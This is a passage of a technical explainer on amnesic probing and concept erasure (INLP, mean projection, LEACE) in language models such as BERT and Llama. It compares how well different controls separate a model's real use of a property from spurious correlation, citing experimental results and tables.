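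Coarse parts of speech, such as noun and determiner, give the clearest result. Removing them lowers accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowers it by less than five, and supplying the labels restores it. Accuracy ends above 94% because the labels help even without a removal. For grammatical relations, random removal does nearly as much harm, and supplying the labels restores only part of the loss. Removing phrase ends did no harm, even though a probe could predict them with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for guessing.

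The types of errors a model makes after a removal also help show what it lost. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 74 points on conjunctions and 9 points on nouns. Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT replaced 200 with a noun or verb before the removal and 3,982 after it. This pattern fits a loss of part-of-speech information much better than a general loss of accuracy.

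### False positives that pass both controls

Kumar and colleagues object that a model can lose accuracy without having used the property. INLP damaged even their clean classifiers, so a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that those classifiers had relied on the concept. Elazar and colleagues had themselves warned that a probe may use any feature that correlates with the label, and urged caution about causal conclusions.

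The earlier noise model can be extended to 768 dimensions by adding dimensions of pure noise. With κ at 0.9, projecting out the difference in means between men and women still lowers the accuracy of the head that ignores gender from 97.7% to 66.0%. Deleting one random direction, the first control, leaves the accuracy almost unchanged. This control therefore supports the false conclusion that the head relies on gender, because it accounts only for how much the projection removes and the drop in accuracy depends on which direction is removed.

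Restoring the gender label doesn't expose the mistake either. The projection leaves the coordinate z_m − 0.8z_p, which mixes profession with gender. A retrained head that also receives the gender label can subtract most of the gender part, which raises its accuracy to 97.0%. This recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, although the original head never used gender. If the projection had deleted both features, the label alone would bring accuracy back only to 90%. Incomplete recovery is therefore evidence that the projection removed information other than gender, but full recovery doesn't rule that out.

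The control described earlier that shuffles gender labels within each profession handles correlation better. In the noise model, projecting out the difference in means for the shuffled labels lowers accuracy to 44%. Using the real labels lowers it only to 66%, so that drop is not evidence that the head used gender. But this control can also hide real use of gender. Shuffling across the whole dataset is a much weaker control because it also destroys the correlation. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), which applies a simplified form of LEACE to models of brain recordings, includes a shuffled control and random subspaces. One of its four conditions for calling a property causal is that removing the property causes a larger drop than removing a random subspace, but none of the conditions concerns the property's correlation with the task.

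### Repeating the experiment without INLP

Some of the damage comes from INLP deleting too many directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the BERT experiment with methods that delete far fewer. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

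| Property removed | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more harm than INLP, so INLP's results don't show what BERT uses. Mean projection and LEACE did more harm than removing random directions in every case. Restoring the labels brought accuracy to at least 96.5% after either method, compared with 87.1% after INLP removed grammatical relations.

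INLP's results also varied between studies. For fine-grained parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues measured 56.5% accuracy after removing random directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured 4.9%. They attribute the difference largely to random factors in INLP, which needed more rounds in their run, so the control also removed more random directions.

The size of a drop is hard to interpret even with the better methods. Removing coarse parts of speech from the same model causes a drop of 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Removing the same number of random directions as a control also doesn't ensure that the embeddings change by the same amount. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed grammatical relations from embeddings of hidden words, the random control changed the embeddings less than either method did. The average cosine similarity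 between old and new embeddings was 0.97 with random directions, compared with 0.81 with mean projection and 0.89 with LEACE.

Neither method solves the problem of correlation, which is extreme in word prediction because a word largely determines its part of speech. For example, "the" is always a determiner. Even if a model stored only the identity of each word and had no general representation of determiners, the average embedding of determiners would still differ from that of nouns, and deleting the difference would make words harder to predict. Balancing the data can't help, since there are no examples of "the" as a noun.

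### Separating a concept from its correlates

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a similar example, a language model that produces only "goes", 70% of the time, and "walk", 30% of the time. One coordinate of its embedding represents whether the verb is singular or plural, and the other represents which verb it is. Deleting the first coordinate is the right way to remove grammatical number. But the choice of verb still reveals the number, so all 0.88 bits of information about it remain. Removing that information completely would require deleting the whole embedding.

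Their solution is to break the correlation inside the embedding. They split each embedding into a concept part and a remainder, then combine the concept part of one embedding with the remainder of another, drawn independently. This yields combinations that the model never produces itself, such as the verb "walk" with a singular. They then use the model's own word probabilities, rather than a probe, to measure the information in each part. An ideal split meets four criteria:

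- erasure: the remainder contains no information about the concept;
- encapsulation: the concept part contains all of it;
- stability: the remainder keeps all other information about the next word;
- containment: the concept part contains no other information.

Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find the concept part for singular and plural verbs in Llama 2. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the projection scored 0.76 for erasure, 0.55 for encapsulation, 1.05 for stability and 0.78 for containment. Removing the concept part took out about three quarters of the information about number without measurable harm to the rest. For grammatical gender in a small French model, erasure was only 0.57 and encapsulation 0.34. Researchers can use these criteria to evaluate a projection but not yet to find one, because optimising them directly is computationally intractable.

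They also compared removal with known effects, using the CEBaB benchmark of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the opinion of the food. The difference between a classifier's predictions for the two versions is the true effect of that aspect, and removing the aspect should predict this effect. The error is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the predicted change points in the right direction and 1 if it is unrelated. For BERT with five sentiment classes, LEACE had an error of 0.77. Replacing the concept part with one from reviews that had the other value reduced the error to 0.58. For GPT-2, the error stayed at about 1 with both methods, so they gave almost no indication of how the predictions would change.

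Replacement can work better than deletion partly because deletion often has no real-world counterpart. A symptom can be absent from a medical report, but a biography with gender erased is neither a man's nor a woman's. *LIBERTy* (2026), a later benchmark of this kind, therefore applies LEACE only to its disease-detection data and calls erasure ill-defined for concepts such as gender. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) treats erasure as a test of whether a variable is necessary, and moving an embedding along the variable's direction as a test of whether the move has predictable effects.

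### Controls in recent studies

Recent studies use stronger controls. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment from each layer of BERT-base. The control was a random erasure matched in energy, so that both changes were the same size. Billa then measured how much closer the embeddings of two nearly identical sentences moved. Erasing negation at layer 11 reduced the distance between them by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the control.

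That measurement shows that LEACE found a direction separating the sentences, but not that BERT uses it. The evidence about behaviour comes from separate tasks, on which the erasures passed 8 of 11 checks that they affected the intended concept. In one of the three failures, BERT was already right 96.3% of the time on a negation task, which Billa considers too easy to show a drop. In another, erasing negation helped on average across the deeper layers, although at layer 6 it lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%. The third failure was on a check that erasing entailment leaves the embeddings largely intact. Billa presents the analysis as supporting evidence only. Matching the energy also doesn't address correlation, since there is no reason to expect a random direction to contain properties that tend to accompany negation.

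Another useful check is whether the removal leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. *LangFIR* (2026) deletes directions specific to one language from Llama 3.1 8B. Prediction loss rises substantially for text in that language and barely changes for other languages, so general damage can't explain the effect. But deleting the directions for English has almost no effect in most layers, even though the model clearly uses English. *LangFIR* suggests that information about English may be entangled with general concepts.

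Later layers can also write a removed direction back, so *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) deletes the direction at three points in every layer. As a control, it also deletes a direction that failed an earlier validation test. This is a fairer control than a random direction because it comes from the same kind of procedure as the direction being studied.

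### What follows from a drop, or from none

Accuracy may reveal little about what a model relies on, as two heads in the noise model show. One ignores gender, and the other gives it half as much weight as profession. The table shows their accuracy before and after projecting out the difference in means, which is computed from either balanced data or data with κ = 0.9.

| Head | Test data | Before removal | After balanced removal | After removal at κ = 0.9 |
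|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender | κ = 0.9 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 66.0% |
| Uses gender | κ = 0.9 | 97.8% | 97.7% | 66.0% |
| Ignores gender | κ = 0.5 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 81.0% |
| Uses gender | κ = 0.5 | 90.5% | 97.7% | 81.0% |

The drop to 66.0% is practically the same for both heads. A drop shows that the model used something in the removed directions, but attributing the drop to the property requires ruling out anything that correlates with the property. The evidence is strongest when the drop remains after removal with balanced data, is larger than the drop from controls of the same size, and affects only behaviour that should depend on the property.

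A result where accuracy doesn't drop is just as ambiguous. On test data with κ = 0.9, balanced removal lowers the second head's accuracy by only 0.1 points, because using gender barely improved it. On balanced test data, the same removal raises its accuracy by 7 points. Accuracy measures whether using a property helps, so counting changed predictions is a better way to tell whether the model uses it. On balanced test data, balanced removal changes about 9% of the second head's predictions and none of the first's. Elazar and colleagues also measured the change in BERT's whole distribution over words. The change was close to zero when they removed information about phrase ends, which makes their negative result more convincing.

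The result of a removal test applies only to linear information at the layer tested. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible in the input, probes for them on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The model may also have used the property at an earlier layer. When the word was hidden, for example, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers.

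Repeating the removal at several values of κ, with the same model and test data, helps separate these explanations. Because the model stays the same, any increase in the drop as κ rises comes from the removal procedure. If the drop vanishes at κ = 0.5, the drops at higher values aren't evidence that the model used the property, but they don't show that it ignored the property either, since both heads in the table follow this pattern. The result at κ = 0.5 is the one to interpret, preferably using a method that deletes few directions, because INLP damaged Kumar and colleagues' clean classifier on Synthetic-Text even at that value.
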